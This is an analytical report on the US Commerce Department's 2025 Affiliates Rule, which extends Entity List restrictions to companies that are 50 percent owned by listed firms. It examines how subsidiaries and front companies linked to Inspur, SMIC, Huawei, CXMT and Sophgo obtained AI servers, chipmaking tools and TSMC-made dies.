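# The subsidiary loophole and AI chip diversion behind the 2025 BIS Affiliates Rule

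## How the Entity List treated subsidiaries before and after September 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. One of its main tools is the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals to which exports need a special licence. For years, listing a company did not automatically restrict its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed Chinese firm that could not buy an American machine could still own a subsidiary that was allowed to buy it.

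On 29 September 2025 BIS moved to close that gap with the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule extends a listed firm's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed firms hold 50 percent or more. BIS suspended it about six weeks later, on 10 November 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, so for now the older treatment of subsidiaries applies again.

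The gap matters for artificial intelligence because the field depends on a narrow range of hardware: the processors that train and run AI models, and the lithography, etching and deposition machines used to make those processors. Restricted Chinese firms, and firms working with them, have obtained both. An ownership rule treats these buyers very differently, because some were subsidiaries of listed firms, while others only shared a state owner with a listed firm or had no known ownership link to one.

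### The list, the licence and the foreign direct product rule

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated 10 November 2025), the grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury adds a party by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. To add a party, the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the party is involved in such activity or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

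A licence is BIS's permission for an export that the rules would otherwise forbid. Some listed firms need a licence for every item under US export controls, others only for certain categories, and BIS most commonly reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement applies whenever a listed firm takes part in the deal as purchaser, forwarding agent, consignee or end user, so a listed firm cannot avoid it by buying on behalf of an unlisted one. The law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) that an item that has come under US jurisdiction mostly stays there through later sales, in any country.

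The foreign direct product rule extends that jurisdiction to some goods that have never been in the United States but were made using US technology. It has several versions. One requires a licence for specified foreign-made goods if a party to the sale is a listed firm that BIS has marked with a footnote. Another covers advanced computing items. The rule allows BIS to restrict what a foundry in Taiwan, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may deliver to a customer in China.

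### The legally distinct standard

Before September 2025, an exporter with a Chinese customer had to check whether the customer was on the Entity List or was a branch or operating division of a listed firm. The licence requirement applied in either case. It covered a branch even if the branch traded under another name, because a branch has no legal existence apart from the company that runs it. A separately incorporated company was "legally distinct", so the listed firm's restrictions did not apply to it unless BIS had listed it by name, regardless of the size of the listed firm's stake. In an older version of its guidance, BIS treated subsidiaries, parent companies and sister companies (those with the same owner as a listed firm) the same way.

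In the Federal Register, BIS wrote that the old restrictions covered a listed firm's branches only in the country under which it had listed the firm. In its example, a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia fell outside the restrictions unless BIS had listed the office too, or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, remarked that this detail seemed to be buried in a compliance aid and asked readers where the regulations spell it out. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the guidance of 10 November 2025, in which BIS states that a listed firm's obligations apply to its branches and mentions no geographical limit. An exporter would be unwise to rely on the Malaysian example while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

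Exporters still had to be careful about sales to unlisted companies under this standard. An unlisted company, whether or not it was tied to a listed firm, could not act as that firm's agent, front or shell. Doing so likely violated General Prohibition 10, which bans dealing in goods with knowledge of an export violation. BIS encouraged exporters who knew that a customer was an affiliate of a listed firm to check that the goods were not ultimately destined for the listed firm and that the affiliate really was a separate legal entity. A customer sharing an address with a listed firm was one "red flag", a warning sign that calls for further inquiry. The exporter then had to verify that the customer was not the listed firm and did not intend to pass the goods to it.

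All of these duties concern goods that end up with the listed firm. They did much less to restrict sales to a subsidiary that installed a machine in its own factory and kept it there. Such a sale could be lawful even if the listed parent owned every share and took all the profit, provided that no other control applied to the item, the country or the use.

BIS argued against the old standard on the grounds that a list of names cannot keep up with the creation of new companies. A listed firm could form a new company and deceive an exporter into supplying it. BIS then had to identify the new company, get the committee's approval and publish another rule, and the listed firm could form another company in the meantime. BIS wrote that it had "frequently published additional final rules" for this purpose and that the risk remained. Gibson Dunn described the pattern as a "whack-a-mole" problem. *Department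 of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS's announcement of the new rule, called the gap "a significant loophole". However, BIS named no companies and counted no cases when it explained why the old standard failed. Its explanation shows that firms had an incentive to exploit the gap, but finding out how far they did so requires looking at actual purchases.

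### Why the gap mattered more for tools than for the best chips

An unlisted subsidiary's advantage depended on what it wanted to buy. Some US controls are country-wide and require a licence for every buyer in a country, listed or not. Others are entity-based and apply only to buyers that BIS has named. An unlisted subsidiary in Shanghai escaped the entity-based controls but was still subject to the country-wide ones.

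Export controls on the most advanced AI chips apply to whole countries. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster traced the present policy to October 2022, when BIS began a series of controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items meant to limit the computing power available to companies headquartered in China. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide, tiered licensing scheme for advanced computing items. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the scheme, but it formally rescinded most of it only on 19 November 2026, when it restored the earlier licence requirements for a set of countries that includes China. Shipping these chips to China therefore required a licence under the original controls, under the worldwide scheme, at least formally, and under the November 2026 rule.

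It is harder to say how the rules in September 2025 treated Chinese-headquartered firms that took delivery in third countries. Morrison Foerster wrote that, from May 2025 onwards, it was unclear which parts of the unenforced scheme still applied. A buyer inside China still needed a licence for the most advanced chips, even under a new company name.

Country-wide controls cover some chipmaking tools, but many others need a licence only if the buyer is a named firm or intends a prohibited use. For those other tools, whether the exporter had to ask BIS at all could depend on whether the Entity List named the buyer. The legally distinct standard benefited subsidiaries most when they bought these tools, and a change in the treatment of subsidiaries could be expected to affect these sales most.

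### The 50 percent test

BIS took its new test from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US economic sanctions. OFAC keeps a list of "blocked" persons whose property Americans may not deal in. It also treats a company as blocked if such persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) set out the rule that the stakes of several blocked persons are added together. BIS reasoned that exporters already screened their customers against this threshold and would find a familiar test easier to apply, although it asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

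The worked example in the Federal Register has four companies, A, B, C and D. Only A and B are on the Entity List. A owns 35 percent of C and B owns 15 percent, for a total of 50 percent, so the rule covers C. C owns 50 percent of D. Because the rule covers C, C's whole stake in D counts as if C were listed, so the rule covers D as well.

D is covered even though A and B together have an economic interest of only 25 percent in it. A's share is 17.5 percent (35 percent of 50 percent), and B's is 7.5 percent (15 percent of 50 percent). The law firm Davis Polk, in *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), compared the mechanism to a light switch, because each company in the chain is either covered or not, and the percentages are not multiplied down the chain. A company half owned by D would also be covered, although A and B's combined economic interest in it would be only 12.5 percent.

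A listed company can own 49 percent of another firm without bringing it under the rule, if the firm has no other listed owner. BIS treats a significant minority holding, like overlapping board membership, as a red flag, so the exporter must examine the sale more closely, but no licence requirement follows automatically. Davis Polk gave an example from Treasury practice in which a listed company, A, owns 49 percent of B and 40 percent of C, while B owns the other 60 percent of C. A's economic interest in C is then about 69 percent (40 percent directly, plus 49 percent of 60). Yet OFAC would not treat C as blocked, because A's stake in B is below the 50 percent threshold and so only A's direct 40 percent of C counts. BIS has not expressly repeated this guidance, but Davis Polk thought it would probably follow the same approach. If it does, a listed firm that has some freedom to rearrange its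 shareholdings could keep them just below 50 percent to avoid the rule.

Once a company is covered, the strictest of its owners' terms apply. In BIS's example, A needs a licence for everything under US export controls and faces a presumption of denial, while B needs one only for items on the Commerce Control List, which names specific controlled goods, and gets case-by-case review. C is subject to A's terms, and would be even if the stakes were reversed and A held only the 15 percent. The foreign direct product rule works similarly. If even one listed owner has a footnote that covers foreign-made goods, the footnote's requirements extend to the company.

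The Affiliates Rule added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for exporters who know that a listed firm owns part of a customer but not how much. The exporter must establish the percentage or obtain a licence, unless a licence exception is available. Liability is strict, so an exporter who did not know that a listed firm owned any of the customer still commits a violation if the stake turns out to be 50 percent or more. Private companies therefore have to do much of the work of tracing ownership, and the cost of this work became one of the main complaints against the rule.

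The test applies only to foreign companies, so a listed firm's U.S. subsidiary is exempt. Gibson Dunn pointed out that OFAC's version has no such exemption. The change also extended the restrictions to listed firms' branches and sales offices abroad, including the one in Malaysia.

A different limit matters more for Chinese state-owned industry. According to BIS guidance reported in the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), the rule extends to companies that listed firms own, but not to the listed firms' owners. The guidance also makes ownership the test, not control. The rule therefore doesn't cover a company merely because it shares an owner with a listed firm. For example, an unlisted state holding company might own all of a listed chipmaker and all of a second, unlisted one. Because the listed chipmaker holds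 no shares in the second, the second can keep buying items that BIS restricts only for listed firms. To stop those sales, BIS would have to list the second chipmaker or the holding company, or show that the goods were going to the listed chipmaker.

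## How unlisted subsidiaries and sister companies bought servers and chipmaking tools

Inspur, a Chinese company that is one of the world's largest makers of data centre servers, is the clearest case of BIS restricting a parent company while leaving its subsidiaries free to buy. BIS added the parent, Inspur Group, to the Entity List on 2 March 2023. According to BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), the group had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. From then on, exporters needed a licence to sell it anything subject to US export controls, including some foreign-made goods, and could expect to be refused.

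When BIS added Inspur to the Entity List, it named none of the company's subsidiaries. Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters a week later that American firms were rushing to work out whether they had to stop selling to those subsidiaries. One subsidiary, traded on a Chinese stock exchange, had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021. The Commerce Department said only that it was reviewing the Entity List addition.

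Two years later, on 25 March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed six Inspur subsidiaries, five under China and one under Taiwan. *Additions to the Entity List* (BIS, 2025) states that they were listed for helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire US items for Chinese government or military projects. BIS did not identify the items, the sellers or the dates, so it is unclear how much the subsidiaries bought between the two listings. Reuters could not immediately determine whether the American chip companies Nvidia and AMD had kept supplying them (*US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*, 2025). Nvidia declined to comment, and AMD and Inspur did not immediately respond.

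Bryan Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used Inspur to defend the Affiliates Rule in *Commerce's 50% Rule Is a National Security Victory* (2025). He argued that omitting Inspur's subsidiaries had made the 2023 listing "nearly meaningless" and that the new rule addresses such failures. However, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Inspur Group owns only one third of Inspur Electronic, the subsidiary that reportedly builds AI servers around the slower Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market. Unless other listed firms held another sixth of the shares, the 50 percent test would not have covered Inspur Electronic in 2023. Exporters would have faced a red flag, and BIS would still have had to list the company by name. The rule might have covered some of the other five subsidiaries, but BIS did not publish Inspur Group's stake in them.

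### Aivres, the American unit

Inspur's California sales unit does business as Aivres. Asia Times traced the name through company filings. In August 2023, five months after BIS listed the parent, Inspur Electronic's interim report called its wholly owned US distribution unit Aivres Systems. An earlier filing had called it Inspur Systems. The April 2024 annual report no longer mentioned the unit. BIS did not name Aivres in 2023 or 2025.

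In September 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of Aivres based on thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts. According to Asia Times's summary, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers containing Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. The ultimate customers were Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba. An Nvidia spokesman replied that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with export rules.

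The Affiliates Rule would not have restricted Aivres, because it applies only to foreign companies. When Nvidia sells chips to Aivres in California, the sale is domestic. Aivres then exports the finished servers as an American company, and needs a licence only if the item, destination, buyer or use requires one.

Asia Times instead argues that the rule would miss Aivres because Inspur reportedly holds only 33 percent of it. This argument is weaker because, according to SiliconANGLE, the one-third stake is Inspur Group's holding in Inspur Electronic, which owns all of Aivres. Once BIS listed Inspur Electronic in March 2025, a listed firm owned 100 percent of Aivres, and the rule would have covered Aivres if it had been incorporated abroad. This assumes that Inspur Electronic still owns Aivres, which is uncertain. A Chinese financial columnist quoted by Asia Times said that Aivres had since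 become a sister company of Inspur Electronic, and some Chinese commentators have named an unlisted state-owned company as its new owner without citing an official announcement.

Accounts also differ on where the servers ended up. Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, another summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that they were diverted from Southeast Asia to China. In the case described in most detail, the chips stayed outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, traces chips from Nvidia to Aivres and then to a company in Jakarta. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used them remotely. Lawyers considered that arrangement legal at the time. The case is better evidence of Chinese firms' access to computing power than of smuggling.

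### SMIC's linked factories

Unlisted buyers had more freedom to buy chipmaking tools, because US controls on many of these machines depend on who the buyer is or what it plans to make. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two factories of SMIC, China's largest foundry, connected by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries silicon wafers between them. One factory is on the Entity List and works on advanced logic chips, the type that does the computing in AI systems. The other is unlisted and may import many advanced tools on the basis that it runs only older processes.

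The track could carry a wafer from the listed building to the one next door for a step that needs a restricted tool, then bring it back. Patel and colleagues regard the two buildings as effectively one factory. They document the track, but their evidence that wafers cross it for this purpose is circumstantial, and they ask readers whether it is believable that the buildings share nothing. They also describe a simpler method, in which a supplier delivers tools to a warehouse and the buyer later moves them into any factory it chooses.

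If SMIC owns at least half of the company that runs the unlisted building, the Affiliates Rule would extend to that company the restrictions BIS imposed when it listed SMIC in December 2020. But those restrictions were fairly loose, because BIS set a presumption of denial only for tools "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips) and reviewed applications for all other tools case by case.

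The bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained licensing records for its 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without action, and 32 were still pending. Another toolmaker filed 66 applications over nearly the same period, and BIS approved 39. The records did not specify the items, though the committee thought it very unlikely that they included the most advanced tools. SMIC therefore got a good deal of its American equipment under BIS licences and did not need a loophole to buy it.

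### The Huawei-linked factories and their owner in Shenzhen

Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI processors, is on the Entity List, but it does not officially own the factories that have attracted the most suspicion. The House committee describes a "clandestine" network of chip factories that Huawei directs. BIS listed one of them, Pengxinwei (PXW), in December 2022, but did not list three others, SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn, until December 2024. During those two years, American toolmakers did not need a licence under the Entity List to sell to those three.

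Between 2022 and 2024, SwaySure, PST and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five leading toolmakers, which are Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. PXW, the factory that BIS had listed early, was a top-30 customer only of ASML and Tokyo Electron. This fits the view that listing a factory cut its American purchases while its unlisted neighbours kept buying. The evidence is not conclusive, because SMIC's Beijing company and the memory maker Yangtze Memory (YMTC) were also top customers of all five, even though BIS had listed both by the end of 2022.

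The committee found through Chinese corporate records that one company, Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, owns the factories PXW, SwaySure and PST, as well as a toolmaker called SiCarrier. The investment company is a subsidiary of the Shenzhen city government's agency for state assets. SiEn is not part of this group. The committee ties it to Huawei through press reports, including one that Huawei had at least seriously discussed investing in it.

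SwaySure and PST are thus sister companies of PXW, and the Affiliates Rule would not have restricted them even if it had been in force when BIS listed PXW in December 2022. Under the rule, listing the investment company would have restricted both if that company owned at least half of each.

Huawei's own listing would not have helped either, unless Huawei or other listed firms held half the shares. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei controls many unlisted factories, but the Affiliates Rule depends on ownership, not control. The rule would cover companies that Huawei owns, such as its chip design arm HiSilicon. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Huawei has invested in more than 60 Chinese semiconductor companies since 2019 and holds a majority of some of them.

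A listed firm can also end an ownership link by selling its shares, as Huawei did with the phone brand Honor in 2020. The sale freed Honor from the restrictions on Huawei. Shenzhen's state assets agency took a substantial stake, which the committee says may have been just under 50 percent.

Patel and colleagues found another company, Pengjin High-Tech, building a factory across the street from PXW. Pengjin was unlisted when they wrote and could import nearly all advanced Western tools. Their evidence is satellite imagery and an incomplete family tree of Huawei-linked companies. It shows that the companies had an opportunity to share equipment, but showing that they did would require shipping or production records.

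The common owner also matters because SiCarrier makes machines meant to replace those of ASML and the other foreign toolmakers, and the committee expects the Shenzhen factories to use their foreign tools to speed up its work. Patel and colleagues describe factories elsewhere in China that install a domestic machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that the domestic maker can calibrate its machine against the foreign readings. A lawful sale to one sister company can therefore help another, even if the ​​foreign machine stays with the company that bought it.

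### CXMT and CXJD

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers. It also plans to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked form of DRAM that AI processors need. The Pentagon added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, but BIS had not put it on the Entity List by the time of the House committee's report. Its sister company Changxin Jidian (CXJD), which also ultimately belongs to Changxin Technology Group, was on neither list. Four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT, and all five sold to CXJD.

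The 50 percent test did not apply here because the Pentagon's list does not trigger it. If BIS listed only CXMT, CXJD would remain outside the Entity List restrictions, as SwaySure and PST were before December 2024, unless CXMT or other listed firms owned at least half of it.

BIS restricts exports to any Chinese factory producing chips beyond certain technical thresholds, whether or not it is listed, and the October 2022 controls covered CXMT's most advanced memory. Patel and colleagues report that a new measurement method in the 2023 rules put the same memory just outside the threshold, and that CXMT also renamed its process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19. CXMT regained access to tools without changing its ownership or manufacturing process.

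### What the toolmakers' sales figures can establish

The House committee's most direct evidence comes from the five toolmakers, which account for an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market. The committee spent 11 months collecting information and used the companies' own revenue data, which it assumed were accurate, for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The companies' fiscal years do not line up exactly. The committee's term "restricted" covers any company on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list or a Treasury list that limits investment, as well as known affiliates, so some of the sales it counts never needed a BIS licence.

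The committee calculated two totals for sales to restricted firms. The first includes only sales made after the US government had restricted the customer. The second includes all sales to customers restricted by February 2025, even sales made before the restriction. A large gap between the two means that a toolmaker was selling to firms shortly before the government restricted them.

Lam Research's sales to already restricted firms fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024, while its sales to all firms restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee inferred that Lam "may have shifted" sales to new companies that were taking over the role of the restricted ones.

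The committee's percentages allow a rough estimate of how much of Lam's Chinese revenue came from firms that were restricted only after they had bought. Firms already restricted at the time of sale provided 29 percent of that revenue in 2023 and 7 percent in 2024. All firms restricted by February 2025, including those, provided 39 percent in 2023 and 59 percent in 2024. Assuming that no customer left the lists, the share from firms restricted after buying rose from about 10 percent (roughly $0.4 billion) to about 52 percent (roughly $3.3 billion).

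These totals show that Lam's customers changed, but not why. On an earnings call quoted by Patel and colleagues, Lam's finance chief said the company's Chinese customer for flash memory tools "went away in '23" and that later growth came from "a different mix entirely". A factory that makes a different kind of chip is a poor substitute for a lost flash memory plant. Some toolmakers also told the committee that customers outside China had cut spending in 2023, so the toolmakers shipped backlogged Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022 instead. That would explain higher total sales to China, but not necessarily the change in which Chinese firms were buying.

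US rules did not stop most of Tokyo Electron's sales to listed firms, so it is a useful comparison for Lam. By the same calculation, the share of its Chinese revenue from customers that were restricted only later rose from about 23 to 30 percent. Part of the change at Lam therefore probably reflects which Chinese factories were expanding, but Lam's change was much larger, which suggests that the Entity List mattered too.

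The committee did not look for illegal activity and did not allege a violation by any toolmaker. Each of the five told the committee that its operations fully complied with applicable export controls or that it had sufficient procedures to comply.

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that the Huawei network alone would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, 27 percent more than in 2023, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite only company reports and SemiAnalysis's own work, so readers can't check how they divided the toolmakers' sales among individual factories. The estimate also depends on which companies they count as Huawei's, which is hard to judge when the registered owner is often a government body. It is an informed estimate of the network's scale, but a weak basis for judging how much an ownership rule would have stopped.

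### Sales outside the American rules

Much of the equipment that reached listed firms came from sellers that the Entity List barely constrained. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together had $786 million in sales to customers that were already restricted, compared with $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron and $2.98 billion for ASML. The American total had fallen by 56 percent since 2022, while the combined total for Tokyo Electron and ASML had more than tripled.

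BIS could have used the foreign direct product rule to restrict these foreign-made tools, as it did in December 2024 for tools made in countries such as Malaysia. According to Patel and colleagues, Lam had been able to make equipment there for listed Chinese factories as long as no American took part. But BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have export controls of their own. McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that Japan and the Netherlands match the American country-wide controls and keep certain advanced tools from advanced Chinese factories, but do not block all tools to those factories as the United States does.

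Chinese orders for ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, show the difference between restricting a machine for all of China and restricting it only for certain factories. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted three of ASML's more advanced models for the whole country, and Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2100i and NXT:2050i, fell to zero in 2024. An older model, the NXT:1980i, needed a licence only for certain advanced factories, and Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. These machines were supposedly for factories making older chips, but the House Select Committee on the CCP notes that they can also make chips at 7 nanometres.

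The Affiliates Rule would have changed little about these sales, because listed firms can directly buy Dutch or Japanese machines and repairs that American restrictions do not cover. McGuire testified that foreign toolmakers still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities, and that China probably could not keep its machines of this type running without ASML's servicing.

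## How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei through Sophgo

Huawei obtained much of the silicon for its AI processors through a buyer with no known ownership link to it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, made the dies, the pieces of silicon that do a processor's computing. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time, reportedly ordered the dies and passed them on to Huawei, though Sophgo denies this.

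### From the 2020 cut-off to the first teardown

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 processor until 2020, when the United States used the foreign direct product rule to stop foundries abroad from supplying Huawei. Huawei turned to SMIC, which struggled to make comparable chips, so Huawei still had good reason to want TSMC's dies. *Export control breach reveals China's continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites reports that as many as 80 percent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process were faulty.

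Sophgo was a believable customer for TSMC-made dies. According to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, it specialises in AI chips for narrow tasks such as video analysis. The House Select Committee on China (2026) told BIS in a letter that Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC, supposedly for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. The letter dates the exports to 2023 and 2024.

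In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study how they were made, examined an Ascend 910B. It matched the main die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process designed for high clock speeds. The packaging, which joins the die to its memory, closely resembled a TSMC technique, but the analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy. If they were right, TSMC sold bare dies and another company packaged them into AI processors.

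TSMC investigated, reported its findings to US authorities and stopped all deliveries to Sophgo. TSMC and Huawei both said they complied with US rules and no longer worked together. Sophgo said it had sent TSMC a detailed report proving that it had nothing to do with the Huawei investigation.

The teardown identified the die's manufacturer but could not identify the customer. Sophgo's name came from Reuters and The Information, which relied on industry and government sources. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported that Reuters's sources later said the chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. Such a match is strong evidence that Sophgo's order supplied Huawei, but it doesn't show how the dies got from one company to the other. According to heise, Baidu and other large Chinese companies were said to have received 910Bs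 since 2022. If so, and if Sophgo's deliveries began only in 2023, the dies in the earliest 910Bs came from another source.

TechInsights found TSMC's dies again a year later in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the samples also contained parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei had a stockpile of dies, so these findings do not mean that TSMC was still supplying it with AI dies in 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the stockpile a "die bank" in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and expected it to run out within nine months of September 2025.

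In the same article, Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei was still using shell companies to get other chips from TSMC. They believe these included Huawei's data centre CPU, made on a more advanced 5-nanometre process, and probably the switches that connect its AI processors. They do not name the shell companies, so this evidence is much weaker than the match between Sophgo's order and the 910B.

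### Sophgo's listing and TSMC's possible fine

BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, when Huawei already had the dies. According to Verdict, BIS did so because TSMC chips had been found in a Huawei processor.

The consequences for TSMC are still unsettled. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so the maximum fine on $500 million of wafers would be about $1 billion. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, noted that it was unclear how or when the matter would be resolved. Sixteen months later the House Select Committee on China still called the penalty "potential", and no fine appears to have followed.

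Taiwan's authorities had weaker legal powers. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* reported in June 2026 that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, although officials were considering much stricter controls. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that the plans have since moved towards criminal penalties. Those penalties are aimed at complete servers rather than dies, which were what Sophgo ordered.

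### How many dies, and how many processors

Estimates of the number of dies have grown. In October 2024 SemiAnalysis described the volume as relatively low. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quoted government officials who put it at more than 2 million. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* also gives 2 million. The Reuters report of April 2025 put the number at nearly 3 million, and by September SemiAnalysis was estimating more than 2.9 million.

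Some of these counts rely on others. The House committee's letter, for example, cites SemiAnalysis for both the claim that Huawei got "millions" of dies and the figure of $500 million of wafers. TSMC has not published how many dies it shipped to Sophgo.

Huawei joins two dies in each 910C, and CSIS reported in March 2025 that about 75 percent of the processors survived packaging. At that rate, 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 working 910Cs, and 2.9 million would yield about 1.09 million. These figures assume that every die went into a 910C, but Huawei also used many of them in the 910B, which needs only one.

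Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs and a quarter of all units failed in packaging, Huawei would have needed between 2.6 and 3.0 million dies for the two years. A stock of 2.9 million could have covered nearly all of that. With only 2 million from TSMC, SMIC would have had to supply at least 600,000. This rough calculation shows why SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei's output would have been far lower without TSMC, but it cannot confirm the 2.9 million estimate, because the shipment figures come from the same firm.

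According to a US estimate, China could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If that is right, the diverted dies amounted to roughly four to five years of production at that rate. Patel and colleagues reject the figure as far too low. They argue that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, and they expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. In their view, the TSMC dies mattered mainly because they gave Huawei something to sell while SMIC caught up.

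Huawei's supply of memory for these processors was also limited. China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, according to Patel and colleagues, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Samsung alone shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of US memory controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Pairing all 2.9 million TSMC dies to make 910Cs would take about 11.6 million stacks, including those lost in failed packages. That left little foreign memory for the dies that SMIC was starting to make in quantity.

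For 2026 they expected China's own memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a press report that US officials had considered far higher estimates of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026. These forecasts differ so widely that they are little help in judging how long the TSMC dies kept Huawei ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

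### Why the 50 percent test would have missed Sophgo

No report has identified a Huawei shareholding in Sophgo, let alone one of 50 percent. heise reported that Micree Zhan, the head of the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, is said to have co-founded Sophgo. Bitmain depends on TSMC for its own chips, so heise thought it would be surprising if a company linked to it had risked that relationship for Huawei's sake. Had the Affiliates Rule been in force in 2023 or 2024, it would not have covered Sophgo unless other listed firms held half the shares.

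The House committee calls Sophgo Huawei's "front company", and CSIS writes of "shell companies". These terms suggest that Huawei directed the orders, but neither source identifies the shareholders. A company can act as a front under a contract, for a fee or as a favour, and the 50 percent test covers none of these arrangements. If Huawei did secretly own half of Sophgo, the rule would have applied, but TSMC would have had to discover the stake to comply.

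Huawei's own listing already made it unlawful to supply Huawei through an unlisted buyer without a licence. But TSMC lacked accurate information about what the dies could do and who would use them. According to the House Select Committee on China, before 2025 a Chinese company could "simply lie" to a foundry about both.

TSMC said in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). That is fair for a company that sells bare dies for others to package, but it is less convincing as an excuse for failing to notice that a customer's design matched a processor Huawei was selling, particularly since TSMC had made the earlier Ascend 910 itself.

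The Affiliates Rule could have helped only after January 2025, when Sophgo was added to the Entity List. Sophgo would then have found it harder to order through a new subsidiary, but another unlisted designer with different owners could still have taken its place.

### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded to this problem with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply with its new requirements from 31 January.

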